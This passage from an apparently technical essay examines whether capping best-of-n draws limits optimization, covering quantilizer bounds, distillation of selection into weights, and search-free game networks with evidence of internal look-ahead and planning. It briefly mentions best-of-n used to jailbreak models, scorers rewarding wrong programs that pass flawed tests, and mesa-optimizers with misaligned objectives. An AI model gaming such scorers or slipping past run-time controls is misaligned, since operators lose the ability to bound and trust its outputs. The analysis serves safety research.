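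Some harnesses have no fixed n and keep sampling until an answer reaches a set score. Beirami and colleagues call this "rewind-and-repeat" and show that it makes every acceptable answer 1/w times as likely, where w is the chance that a single draw is acceptable. This is a quantilizer with q = w. The operator sets the required score, but w also depends on the model and the task. The factor is 14 if one program in 14 passes the tests, and 10,000 if one in 10,000 does. With a limit of n attempts, no answer can become more than n times as likely. Without a limit, the operator can at least use the logs to estimate the drift, measured as KL divergence. For an answer that took M attempts, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), which equals the KL divergence on average.

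A cap also applies to each request separately, so the risk adds up across requests. In the example with one bad output in a million, the chance of at least one case on a given day is about 10% with single draws and can reach 80% with best-of-16. A user who regenerates an answer ten times and keeps a favourite has chosen among 160 draws, even though the operator set the cap at 16. Attackers can do this deliberately. Beirami and colleagues cite work that uses best-of-n for jailbreaking, getting a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. MIRI reports a related weakness of quantilizers, which Taylor showed can behave poorly in repeated games.

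### When more draws lower true quality

The factor-n bound limits harm from events that were already rare. It also partly explains how a flawed scorer lowers the quality of ordinary answers. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so if the scorer's mean squared error is ε² on single draws, it is at most n × ε² on the answers best-of-n returns, and the average error on those answers is at most √n × ε.

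That term appears in the main theorem of *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, which compares best-of-n with any better policy one might wish to match. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, the shortfall in true reward is at most about

C/n + √n × ε.

C measures how poorly the sampled model covers the better policy's answers. It is the density ratio of the better policy to the sampled model, averaged over those answers. The first term shrinks as n grows because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows with n because more draws make the scorer more likely to pick a bad answer by mistake.

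With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.67 at n = 16, 0.2 at n = 100 and 0.41 at n = 1,600. These figures show only the shape of the curve because the bound omits constants. The theorem's best n depends on C and ε, which an operator seldom knows. According to the paper, the best n may be impossible to find, especially for individual prompts. In the paper's experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with n and then fell, while the scorer's rating kept rising.

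Even with the ideal n, the bound on best-of-n's shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, again ignoring constants. The paper proposes a method that reaches the better rate. It accepts each draw with a probability that rises with the score, and a parameter β keeps the density ratio below roughly 1/β however many draws the harness makes. The guarantee then no longer worsens as n grows, but the operator has to choose β, whose ideal value again depends on C and ε.

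Sriraman and Block dispute part of this conclusion. They argue that squared error is an odd measure for best-of-n, because doubling every score changes the error but not which answer wins. They instead measure a scorer by how often it misjudges which of two typical answers is better, and a system by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answer beats one from the sampled model. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the method from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* can be arbitrarily worse than their own variant.

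Best-of-n sampling can still do damage when n is too large. Suppose 0.5% of a model's answers are the worst it produces, but the scorer ranks them above all others and judges everything else correctly. The scorer then gets 99% of comparisons between two answers sampled from the model right. Best-of-16 returns one of the bad answers 7.7% of the time, best-of-200 does so 63% of the time, and best-of-1,000 almost always does. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that avoids this by penalizing a selection rule to the extent that it raises any answer's probability above M times its original value, for a chosen M.

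The right measure depends on which failures the operator worries about. A win rate suits a chat assistant whose answers are all acceptable but differ in quality. However, a deleted database lowers the win rate no more than a clumsy sentence does, because each is one lost comparison, so a result about win rates offers little assurance against rare disasters.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study a softer selection rule that picks among the n draws at random, with weights proportional to e^(β × score). A large β gives ordinary best-of-n, and β = 0 gives a single draw. They find that the softer rule reduces the damage from overoptimization, especially when the scorer is poor. The softer rule also tightens the factor-n bound. With scores between 0 and 1, β = 2 and n = 16, no outcome can become more than 5.3 times as likely as in a single draw.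 At the same β, the factor stays below e², or about 7.4, for any n.

### The bound is relative to the policy sampled from

Each of these guarantees limits how much selection can multiply a probability that training has already fixed. If an operator can choose between two models, a bad output might have a probability of one in a billion under the first and one in a thousand under the second. On 100,000 requests a day, the first model with best-of-16 produces an average of at most 0.0016 bad outputs a day, while the second produces an average of 100 with no selection at all. The first system is at least 60,000 times safer despite its higher n, and an operator couldn't tell this from the sampling settings.

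*Quantilizers and Generative Models* reaches a similar conclusion about quantilizers built on language models. They need a base distribution that can be sampled many times without producing a bad output, and nobody knows how to write one down. Training a model on human text gives only an approximation, which may include the outputs of people or imagined machines that no one should trust. A commenter replied that the safety lost to filtering is probably unimportant compared with the danger that the training distribution was never safe. For moderate n on complete answers, the arithmetic supports the commenter. Lowering n from 16 to 1 can reduce the rate of a bad output at most sixteenfold, while two models run with the same settings can differ in that rate by a factor of a million.

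## Training the effect of selection into the weights

Under P2, a single sample comes from a known, weakly optimized starting point. A developer can undermine this with distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the outputs of a procedure that uses more compute, such as best-of-n itself. One draw from the trained model then resembles the best of many draws from the old one, even though the operator still has n set to 1.

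### Copying best-of-n into the model

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, developed such a method at Google DeepMind. They begin with the exact best-of-n formula for answers without ties, which Beirami and colleagues also give. Write u for the fraction of the reference model's draws that score no higher than y, and u⁻ for the fraction that score strictly lower. Since u − u⁻ is the reference probability of y, the formula factors into three parts:

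best-of-n(y) = uⁿ − (u⁻)ⁿ = reference(y) × uⁿ⁻¹ × [1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹], with r = u⁻/u.

The factor uⁿ⁻¹ makes low-ranked answers rare. The bracket, which lies between 1 and n, corrects for drawing the same answer more than once. The model almost never writes the same long program twice, so for such programs u⁻ and u are nearly equal and the bracket is close to n.

This distribution is also the solution to a standard training problem. In reinforcement learning, developers often penalize drift, so that training maximizes

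average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The best possible policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Best-of-n multiplies it by uⁿ⁻¹ times the bracket. The two agree exactly if β = 1/(n − 1) and the reward is ln u plus a small term for the bracket, which is at most 0.18 for n = 16. A developer who trains with this reward and a β of 1/15 therefore aims for the same distribution that an operator gets from best-of-16.

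The reward ln u depends only on an answer's rank. It is 0 for the best answer, −0.69 for the median one and −4.6 for one at the first percentile, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding bad answers. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that training on this reward is less prone to exploiting the scorer's mistakes than training on raw scores. But the scorer still determines the rank, so a wrong program that passes every test gets the full reward.

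BOND's loss combines two equally weighted KL divergences to move the model toward the best-of-n distribution. The developer reduces KL(best-of-n ‖ model) by sampling n answers from the reference, keeping the winner and fine-tuning the model on it. This pushes the model to cover everything that best-of-n might return. Reinforcement learning reduces KL(model ‖ best-of-n). The model generates an answer, the program estimates u by comparing that answer with other draws (16 in the main experiments), and the update favours answers with a high ln u. This concentrates the model on likely winners.

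J-BOND, a version that takes less compute, samples one answer from the model and two from a lagging copy of it. The model's answer gets a penalty of ln 16 if it scores below both of the copy's answers, and no penalty otherwise. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is a quarter of ln 16, or 0.69, which matches the exact reward at that rank.

### Ten rounds of best-of-4

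A developer can repeat the procedure, using the trained model as the new reference. Suppose one round has taught the model to write answers as good as the best of four from the original model. Choosing the best of four answers from the trained model is then equivalent to choosing the best of 16 from the original, because each of the four is already as good as a best of four. In general, best-of-n applied M times equals best-of-n^M, as long as the scorer stays the same and each round reaches its target.

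| What the developer and operator do | Equivalent number of draws from the original model | KL from the original model | Bits of selection | Setting the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one draw | 1 | 0 nats | 0 | 1 |
| One round of best-of-4, one draw | 4 | 0.6 nats | 2 | 1 |
| Five rounds, one draw | 1,024 | 5.9 nats | 10 | 1 |
| Ten rounds, one draw | 1,048,576 | 12.9 nats | 20 | 1 |
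| Ten rounds, then best-of-4 at run time | 4,194,304 | 14.2 nats | 22 | 4 |

Bits of selection are the base-2 logarithm of the equivalent number of draws. In the last row, the whole system has 22 bits, 2 of which are visible in the operator's setting. Lowering the cap from 4 draws to 1 removes those 2 bits and leaves the other 20.

Training reaches the same level of selection with far fewer draws. Ten rounds with four draws per prompt in each take 40 draws per prompt, whereas best-of-1,048,576 would take more than a million for every answer. The number of rounds is an exponent (4^10 = 1,048,576), just as the number of steps is when a harness selects step by step.

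Sessa and colleagues tested the repeated version on a T5 language model that writes summaries. When they trained toward a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16, the reward levelled off, earlier for smaller n. When they instead repeated best-of-2 or best-of-4 and updated the reference every 1,000 steps, the reward kept rising. At the same KL divergence, the answers from the repeated runs ranked about as high as those from the fixed runs.

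J-BOND has no separate rounds, because the lagging copy follows the model continuously. The equivalent n therefore depends on how long training runs and how fast the copy moves, and developers don't have to choose or record it. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, KL divergence grew roughly linearly with training. If all of that divergence came from selection, each additional nat would multiply the equivalent n by about 2.7. Google DeepMind used J-BOND for several open models, including Gemma 1.1, which anyone can download and run with one draw per prompt.

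### Multiplying the two factors

Maximum density ratios multiply, which gives an inequality for any kind of training. Let D be the maximum density ratio of the trained policy to the reference, and let A be any set of answers. With best-of-n on top of the trained policy,

system(A) ≤ n × policy(A) ≤ n × D × reference(A).

The total factor is at most n × D, where n is known to the operator and D comes from the developer's side. If every round in the table reached its target exactly, D would be at most 4¹⁰.

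The system comes close to the full product, n × D, when an output is rare and both the training scorer and the run-time scorer rank it at the top. Suppose a harmful output of this kind has a reference probability of one in a billion. At 100,000 requests a day, the reference model produces it about once in 27 years. After ten exact rounds of best-of-4, the trained model produces it about 105 times a day with single draws and 419 times a day with best-of-4. Lowering the run-time cap from 4 to 1 therefore cuts the rate by a factor of four, but leaves it about a million times higher than the reference model's. If the two scorers disagree, run-time selection can undo some of the training, and the true factor may be far below n × D.

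For ordinary reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the formula for the best possible policy gives a value for D. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that policy multiplies no probability by more than e^(1/β). For β = 0.1 this is about 22,000, and for β = 0.05 it is about 485 million. A developer who disclosed β and the range of the rewards would give operators a ceiling on D, but the ceiling would hold only if training ended exactly at the optimum, and real training doesn't.

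### How closely training reaches its target

Sessa and colleagues tracked the KL divergence between the T5 model and the best-of-n distribution in both directions, using estimates from 32 samples per prompt. Training with the combined loss lowered both divergences, whereas training on either one alone left the other higher. This held for n = 4, 8 and 16.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, to imitate best-of-8 sampling in dialogue. A single draw from the trained model won about 85% of comparisons with the original model. The best of n draws beats one more draw from the same model with probability n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. Best-of-8 would therefore win 88.9% of comparisons, and a win rate of 85% corresponds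 to an n of 5.7. By this measure, training transferred about 2.5 bits of selection (log₂ 5.7) out of 3 (log₂ 8).

Such a shortfall lowers the total but doesn't change the conclusion much. If each round of best-of-4 achieved only what best-of-3 would, ten rounds would be equivalent to 59,049 draws, or 15.8 bits instead of 20. That is still far more than the 2 bits in the operator's setting.

The result depends heavily on the training method. Fine-tuning on the winners alone has the right target in theory, but Gui and colleagues saw only marginal gains from it. Their method also compares the best and worst of the eight answers. Under exact best-of-8, the log-ratio of the best answer's probability to the worst one's should rise by about 18 nats on average. An answer can become at most eight times as likely, which is 2.1 nats, so nearly all of the rise must come from making bad answers less likely.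 A model trained only on this comparison can reach that ratio by lowering both probabilities, as long as the worst answer's falls further. In the experiments, the freed probability tended to go to very long answers. Training on the winners at the same time prevented this.

Competing methods with similar win rates nearly doubled the average answer length, and the estimated KL divergence did not reflect this change. A KL figure from the developer would therefore give an operator an incomplete account of how the model had changed.

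Imperfect imitation can also overshoot the selection it imitates. In the earlier example of a program written in 20 steps, the reference model takes the riskier of two equally likely options at every step in about one program per million. If the scorer gives one point per riskier option, the winners of best-of-4 on complete programs contain 12.3 riskier options on average instead of 10. A trained model that picks up only this average and treats the steps as independent takes the riskier option 61% of the time at each step. It takes the riskier option at all 20 steps in about 59 programs per million, some 60 times the reference rate. Exact best-of-4 would at most quadruple the reference rate. After three such rounds of training, the rate is about 2%, whereas exact best-of-64 would keep it below 0.01%.

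A large network can learn how steps depend on each other, so the effect should usually be weaker than this. But the example shows that a developer who trains toward best-of-n cannot assume that D is at most n. A small KL divergence from the target doesn't guarantee this bound either, because rare outputs contribute little to the divergence.

Another objection is that training can reinforce only the answers that appear in its samples. An output with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in a few million training draws, so the figure of 105 cases a day overstates the effect of a real run on many such outputs. This objection is sound for an output that depends on one very unlikely step, but weak for an output built from common steps, because those steps appear often in the samples and training can raise the probability of each.

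The inequality gives no limit if the trained model can produce an output to which the reference gives zero probability, because D is then infinite. This can happen when the reference is a model sampled with a rule that discards unlikely tokens. A language model sampled at temperature 1 without such a rule gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so D is finite, though it may be extremely large.

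A harness selects on every prompt it receives, while training selects only on the prompts in its dataset and relies on the network to generalize. On an unfamiliar prompt, the trained model may be much closer to the reference than the table suggests. D can differ for every prompt, and the inequality uses its value for the prompt at hand. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, trained models on one set of mathematics problems and found clear gains on two others. Both are similar to the training set, so these gains are weak evidence of how training affects other kinds of requests.

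### Direct and amortized optimization

Some alignment researchers think it matters for safety that a distilled model answers without comparing a million candidates. They distinguish direct from amortized optimization, terms that come from Bayesian statistics. Direct optimization searches for a solution to the case at hand, as best-of-n does, or a chess program that searches the tree of moves from the current position. Amortized optimization learns a function from many solved cases and applies it to a new case in one pass, so the computation spent finding solutions is reused in all later cases. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes the same tradeoff for language models. It treats sampling, search and revision at run time as different ways to minimize a single score, and fine-tuning as a way to do that work during training instead of on every input.

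The case for amortized systems being safer is that they stay tied to their training data. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can find a solution unlike anything it has produced before. A chess program that searches for moves needs only the rules and a fast computer, while one that relies purely on learned responses needs to see millions of games. More computation brings an amortized system closer to the distribution of its data. If that distribution contains few dangerous outputs, a more capable model should be safer, and the main remaining risk is that it generalizes wrongly. On this view, a model trained on today's internet and asked for a textbook from the year 2100 would write what people today imagine such a book would contain.

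If this is right, it supports half of P2. An evaluator could learn how a model behaves by sampling it on prompts like those in training, and could expect few surprises on similar prompts.

The weak point is the source of the data. BOND trains the model on the results of selection, so staying close to the data preserves the effect of selection. After ten exact rounds of best-of-4, half of the model's answers would rank among the top one in 1.5 million of the reference model's. Reinforcement learning in general uses extra computation to generate more data, and the more thoroughly it explores, the more of the solutions a direct optimizer would find end up in the dataset. Removing the unwanted ones could then be as hard as restricting the search would have been. Critics add that one can describe any system as modelling some distribution, so the description alone does not show whether the distribution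 is benign.

People also disagree about what a trained network does internally. Proponents of the distinction doubt that a fixed number of layers leaves much room for powerful search, but they accept that such search might arise, especially when the model writes many tokens. Others reply that nobody knows what kind of network search requires. This dispute matters for P3 but not for P2, because a model that has merely memorized what to do can be as far from the reference as one that searches.

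The distinction does matter for mistakes specific to one prompt. If a project's tests contain a flaw unlike any in training, a harness that draws 1,000 programs and runs the tests on each may well find a program that exploits the flaw. A distilled model that answers in one pass without running the tests has had no chance to learn that flaw. A cap on draws therefore remains more useful against new flaws than against familiar ones, provided the model doesn't run its own tests within a sample.

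### Models trained for a particular number of draws

BOND and BoNBoN are designed to make a single sample good. A developer can also train a model to do well under the selection procedure that will later be applied to its outputs. The effect of the operator's setting then depends on which setting the developer expected.

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, treat the run-time procedure as an operation on the policy and train for the quality of the result. Suppose the model answers a problem correctly with probability p. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers maximizes ln p. If the system will draw N answers and needs only one correct, the developer should maximize ln[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] instead. By the chain rule, this multiplies the ordinary update by

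w = N × p × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ / [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ].

For N = 64, the weight is 0.72 for a problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts and 0.008 for one it solves once in ten. Sixty-four attempts will almost certainly include a solution to the easier problem, so training concentrates on the harder one.

Chow and colleagues use a similar idea in reinforcement learning. Their system draws N answers, a scorer chooses one, and the update depends on whether the chosen answer is correct. With Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, training worked substantially better when answers were selected by the scorer that would be used later than when they were selected by correctness, so the model had adapted to that scorer as well as to the number of draws. A version designed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 programs is correct, raised it from 61.6% to 67.1% on HumanEval, while ordinary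 reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

The effect on a single draw varies. The table compares models trained for several draws with a baseline. The baseline is the original model in the first row and a model with ordinary training in the others. The figures in the last two rows are rewards from experiments by Ousherovitch and Tewari with a model that generates protein sequences.

| Task | Trained for | One draw: baseline → trained for n | Many draws: baseline → trained for n |
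|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Gemma 2B | Best-of-32 | 22% → 26% | 26.8% → 30.8% (32 draws, learned scorer) |
| Mathematics, Mistral 7B | One success in 64 | 15.8% → 13.5% | 59.8% → 67.6% (64 draws, any correct) |
| Proteins, reward with two peaks | Best-of-8 | 3.18 → 9.82 | 10.06 → 12.16 (32 draws) |
| Proteins that must complement an input | Best-of-8 | 7.26 → 5.67 | 8.89 → 9.94 (32 draws) |

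The drop for Mistral at one draw is about as large as its statistical error, so it may be due to chance, but the gain at 64 draws is better supported. In the protein task with two peaks, ordinary reinforcement learning settled on a low peak that was easy to reach. Training for best-of-8 tolerated the failures between the peaks and found the higher one. A single draw from that model scored 9.82, more than the best of 16 draws from the ordinary model, which scored 8.25. Capping such a system at one draw leaves most of the gain in place. In the other protein task, complementing an input, training for best-of-8 produced more varied sequences, which made single draws worse and selected ones better.

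Models trained for selection among many draws look weaker in a single-sample test than they are in use. Going from 1 draw to 64 raised the ordinary Mistral model's score by 44 percentage points, and raised the score of the model trained for 64 draws by 54. The factor-n bound still applies to both, but an operator cannot assume that a cap will have the same effect on two models, even if they have the same architecture and similar scores at one draw. The operator therefore needs new measurements at each setting whenever the developer retrains the model.

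## Game-playing networks with their search switched off

P2, the premise that a single sample is a known and weakly optimized starting point, is easier to test in board games than in language, because an operator can turn a game engine's search setting down to zero and measure the network's own strength from match results. Strength is usually measured in Elo, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of games.

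### AlphaGo Zero with and without its tree search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learns Go purely by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for every move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value). Before each move in training, a tree search uses both outputs to run 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree, always choosing the move with the highest sum of two terms. The first is the average value of the positions already reached through that move, and the second is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N counts earlier visits. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates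 the averages along the path. Simulations therefore go mostly to moves the policy favours at first, and later to moves with high average values.

The visit counts then serve as training data. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 10%, but the search spent 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The training target for that move is then 75%. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, training minimizes

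(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × ln p(a),

where z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v the predicted result, π(a) the search's probability for move a, and p(a) the network's. The second term is smallest when p equals π, so the network learns to produce in one forward pass what the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. This is distillation, and it compounds in the same way as repeated rounds of best-of-4, because the next search starts from the improved network. A three-day run took 4.9 million games. At 200 moves a game, that is about 1.6 trillion simulations.

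After a longer, 40-day run with a larger network, Silver and colleagues rated several Go programs at five seconds per move. One was the network alone, which played its most probable move.

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
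| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The search adds 2,130 Elo points. The standard Elo formula implies that the full system would beat its own network at odds of about 200,000 to one. No match could confirm such odds directly, so the figure depends on results against programs of intermediate strength. Still, switching off the search makes this system much weaker, which is a point in favour of run-time limits.

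But the network alone is rated only 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, which ran its own tree search on 176 graphics processors. Under the Elo formula, the network would be expected to win about 37% of games between them. Without search, AlphaGo Zero therefore plays nearly as well as a program that beat the European champion, and all of that strength came from training that began with random moves.

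### The rate at which training replaces search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search a given amount of training can replace in the game of Hex. Two players place tokens on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with the method of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. On the 9×9 board, Jones then varied the size of the search tree from 1 position to 512.

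For every tenfold increase in training compute, players of the same strength needed about 15 times less compute at run time. This trade-off held until the tree contained a single position, which means no search. If the whole saving comes from shrinking the tree rather than the network, replacing a 64-position search takes about 34 times as much training compute, and replacing a 512-position search about 200 times as much. Training is a one-time expense, while search uses compute at every move. A developer who expects a model to play enough games therefore has a financial reason to move the optimization into training, where a run-time cap does not limit it.

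Jones had expected a much worse rate for training, because a search at run time only has to find a good move for one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

Another of Jones's findings gives a rough way to convert Elo into bits of selection. A player with twice the compute of its opponent won about two thirds of the games. The same odds hold in a simpler contest, in which one player draws 2n random numbers, the other draws n, and the highest number wins. Jones warns that the agreement may be a coincidence. If it is not, odds of 2 to 1 correspond to one bit, or about 120 Elo points, and AlphaGo Zero's search contributes roughly 17.7 bits. That is a lot for a five-second search, which allows roughly 20,000 simulations at the speed of the three-day run, but the program searches before every move, and small advantages accumulate over a long game.

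Jones measured the exchange rate between training and search using small networks, with at most eight layers of 1,024 neurons, on a game that the best of them played almost perfectly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) mentions that Neumann and Gros found a similar relation between strength and training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. That supports Jones's main finding about training, but the exchange rate could be quite different in another game.

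### Chess without search

AlphaGo Zero's network and its search developed together. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) instead trained a network to imitate Stockfish 16, an existing chess engine that uses search. They had Stockfish rate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion ratings and would have taken one processor about 24 years. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 270 million parameters then learned to predict the ratings.

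The trained network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, matching the whole winning sequence in each. Only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data, so memorization cannot explain the result. In fast games on Lichess, it reached an Elo of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because they are poorly matched between the two groups of players, because people resign lost positions while programs play on, and because programs take more advantage of the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

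"Without search" also needs some qualification, because the system still uses outer selection, though it looks only one move ahead. The network rates one move at a time, so the surrounding software runs it on each legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the highest-rated one. In games on Lichess, the software also consulted Stockfish when the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%, because the network otherwise tended to play aimlessly in winning positions. In a smaller experiment, a network that chose its move in a single pass solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for one that rated every move. Most of this difference seems to come from the amount of training data, since rating every move yields many more examples per position.

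The same team ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. Each played with its policy network alone, with its value network alone, and with a search of 400 simulations per move. A value network only rates positions, so an engine using it alone has to compare the positions its legal moves lead to.

| Engine | Policy network alone | Value network alone | 400 simulations |
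|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The network that Ruoss and colleagues distilled from Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move scored 2,299 in this tournament, about the same as Leela's policy network. Stockfish at that setting scored 2,711, a difference that implies it would win about 91% of the points against the distilled network. Distillation was therefore far from complete, and it is unclear whether a larger network would close the gap.

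Search adds 693 points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's. But Leela's value network alone is only 52 points weaker than AlphaZero with 400 simulations. An operator who replaced AlphaZero with Leela and cut the visible search setting from 400 simulations to none would have lost little strength. The engines differ in network size, training and inputs, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training. Which difference is responsible doesn't matter to this operator, because none of them is a run-time setting.

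Later networks are even stronger. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, presents a transformer adapted to chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that versions similar in size to their own network play better and need less computation. One of these networks found the king walk across the board from a famous game by grandmaster Nigel Short, which the paper gives as an example of long-term planning.

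### What a mesa-optimizer is

These ratings contradict P2 for game-playing networks. They do not settle P3, the premise that a single sample contains no further search that the settings don't limit. A network might play well because it has learned an enormous number of patterns, or because it works out future moves internally.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for the second possibility. A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that itself searches for outputs that score high on an objective it represents. "Mesa" marks the contrast with the base optimizer, the training process that produced the model. A network qualifies only if it represents alternatives, scores them, and bases its output on the scores. A network that has only stored good replies does not qualify, however well it plays. A mesa-optimizer's objective could differ from the one used in training,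 which is the main reason the concept matters for safety.

Strength in matches can't distinguish a mesa-optimizer from a large store of patterns. The evidence has to come from inside the network.

### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a Leela policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network processes the 64 squares much as a language model processes tokens, keeping a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each square at each layer. Researchers can therefore examine which squares the network's choice of move depends on.

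Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that require calculation, so they took 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept only the 22,500 that the full Leela network solved and a weaker version could not. They counted each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the first player's next move after the opponent's reply. A network that looks ahead should use information about the third move when it chooses the first.

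In the first test, they made a small change to each position, such as removing a pawn, chosen to alter Leela's preferred move but hardly affect the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations of one square, at one layer, with those from the altered position. If Leela's choice changed, that square held information the choice depended on. Replacing the activations on the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average at layer 10, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's landing square and the altered square, replacing the activations of the most influential square in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

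The second test examined attention, the mechanism that carries information between squares. One component in a late layer often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting this connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing all 4,095 of the component's other connections had a much smaller effect. Other components link squares according to how a particular piece moves. When Jenner and colleagues blocked those components from passing on the consequences of the third move, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

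Finally, they trained a simple classifier to predict the third move's landing square from the network's activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same classifier on a network with random weights.

A network can look ahead along one promising line without comparing it with others, and Jenner and colleagues did not test for comparison. Cruz (2025) tested for it in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disturbing the squares in one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it had computed both. Cruz also found look-ahead as far as the fifth move and, faintly, the seventh, which seems to be close to the network's limit.

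### When the network computes the right move and plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) that look-ahead does not always determine which move the same network plays. They fed the activations from each intermediate layer directly into the network's output stage, which shows the move it would play if the remaining layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The researchers call these "forgotten" puzzles and collected 8,648 that met the same difficulty standards as the solved ones.

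The look-ahead still worked in these positions. The landing square of the third move had an unusually large influence, and a classifier could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. But the correct moves were unusually aggressive. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move in 68.3% of them. About a fifth of the puzzles were checkmates in two.

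Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. They tested this by adding a fixed vector to the activations in a late layer, which made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. It remains unknown which components produce the preference.

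Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the training objective was at fault by running the search from Leela's training procedure on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the objective would have rewarded the solution if such positions had occurred in training. The failure therefore lies in how the network generalized.

For P2, this means a test with search switched off can understate what a network has computed. The same network's value output rated the correct move above the chosen one in 97% of the forgotten puzzles, and the full engine found the solution with enough search. Some of search's apparent contribution may therefore come from recovering answers that the network had already found and discarded.

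### A planner in a Sokoban network

The clearest description of internal planning comes from work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no tree search to imitate. The network runs its three layers three times before each action and carries its activations over to the next action.

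Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network stores its plan in a form they could read directly. It keeps many grids of numbers, each in the shape of the board. A high number on a square in one of the "down" grids, for example, means that a box on that square will move down later. They classified 59 of these grids as carrying the plan and 37 as doing other work. When they erased what the 59 had retained from earlier steps, the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of grids erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

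The weights between the grids show how the network builds a plan:

1. It marks short path segments next to the boxes and the targets.
2. On each pass, it extends the segments by a few squares, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a segment and erase it, so that another route can take its place.
4. Where two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

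The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. This is good evidence that they had identified what those weights do. They found the same structures in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

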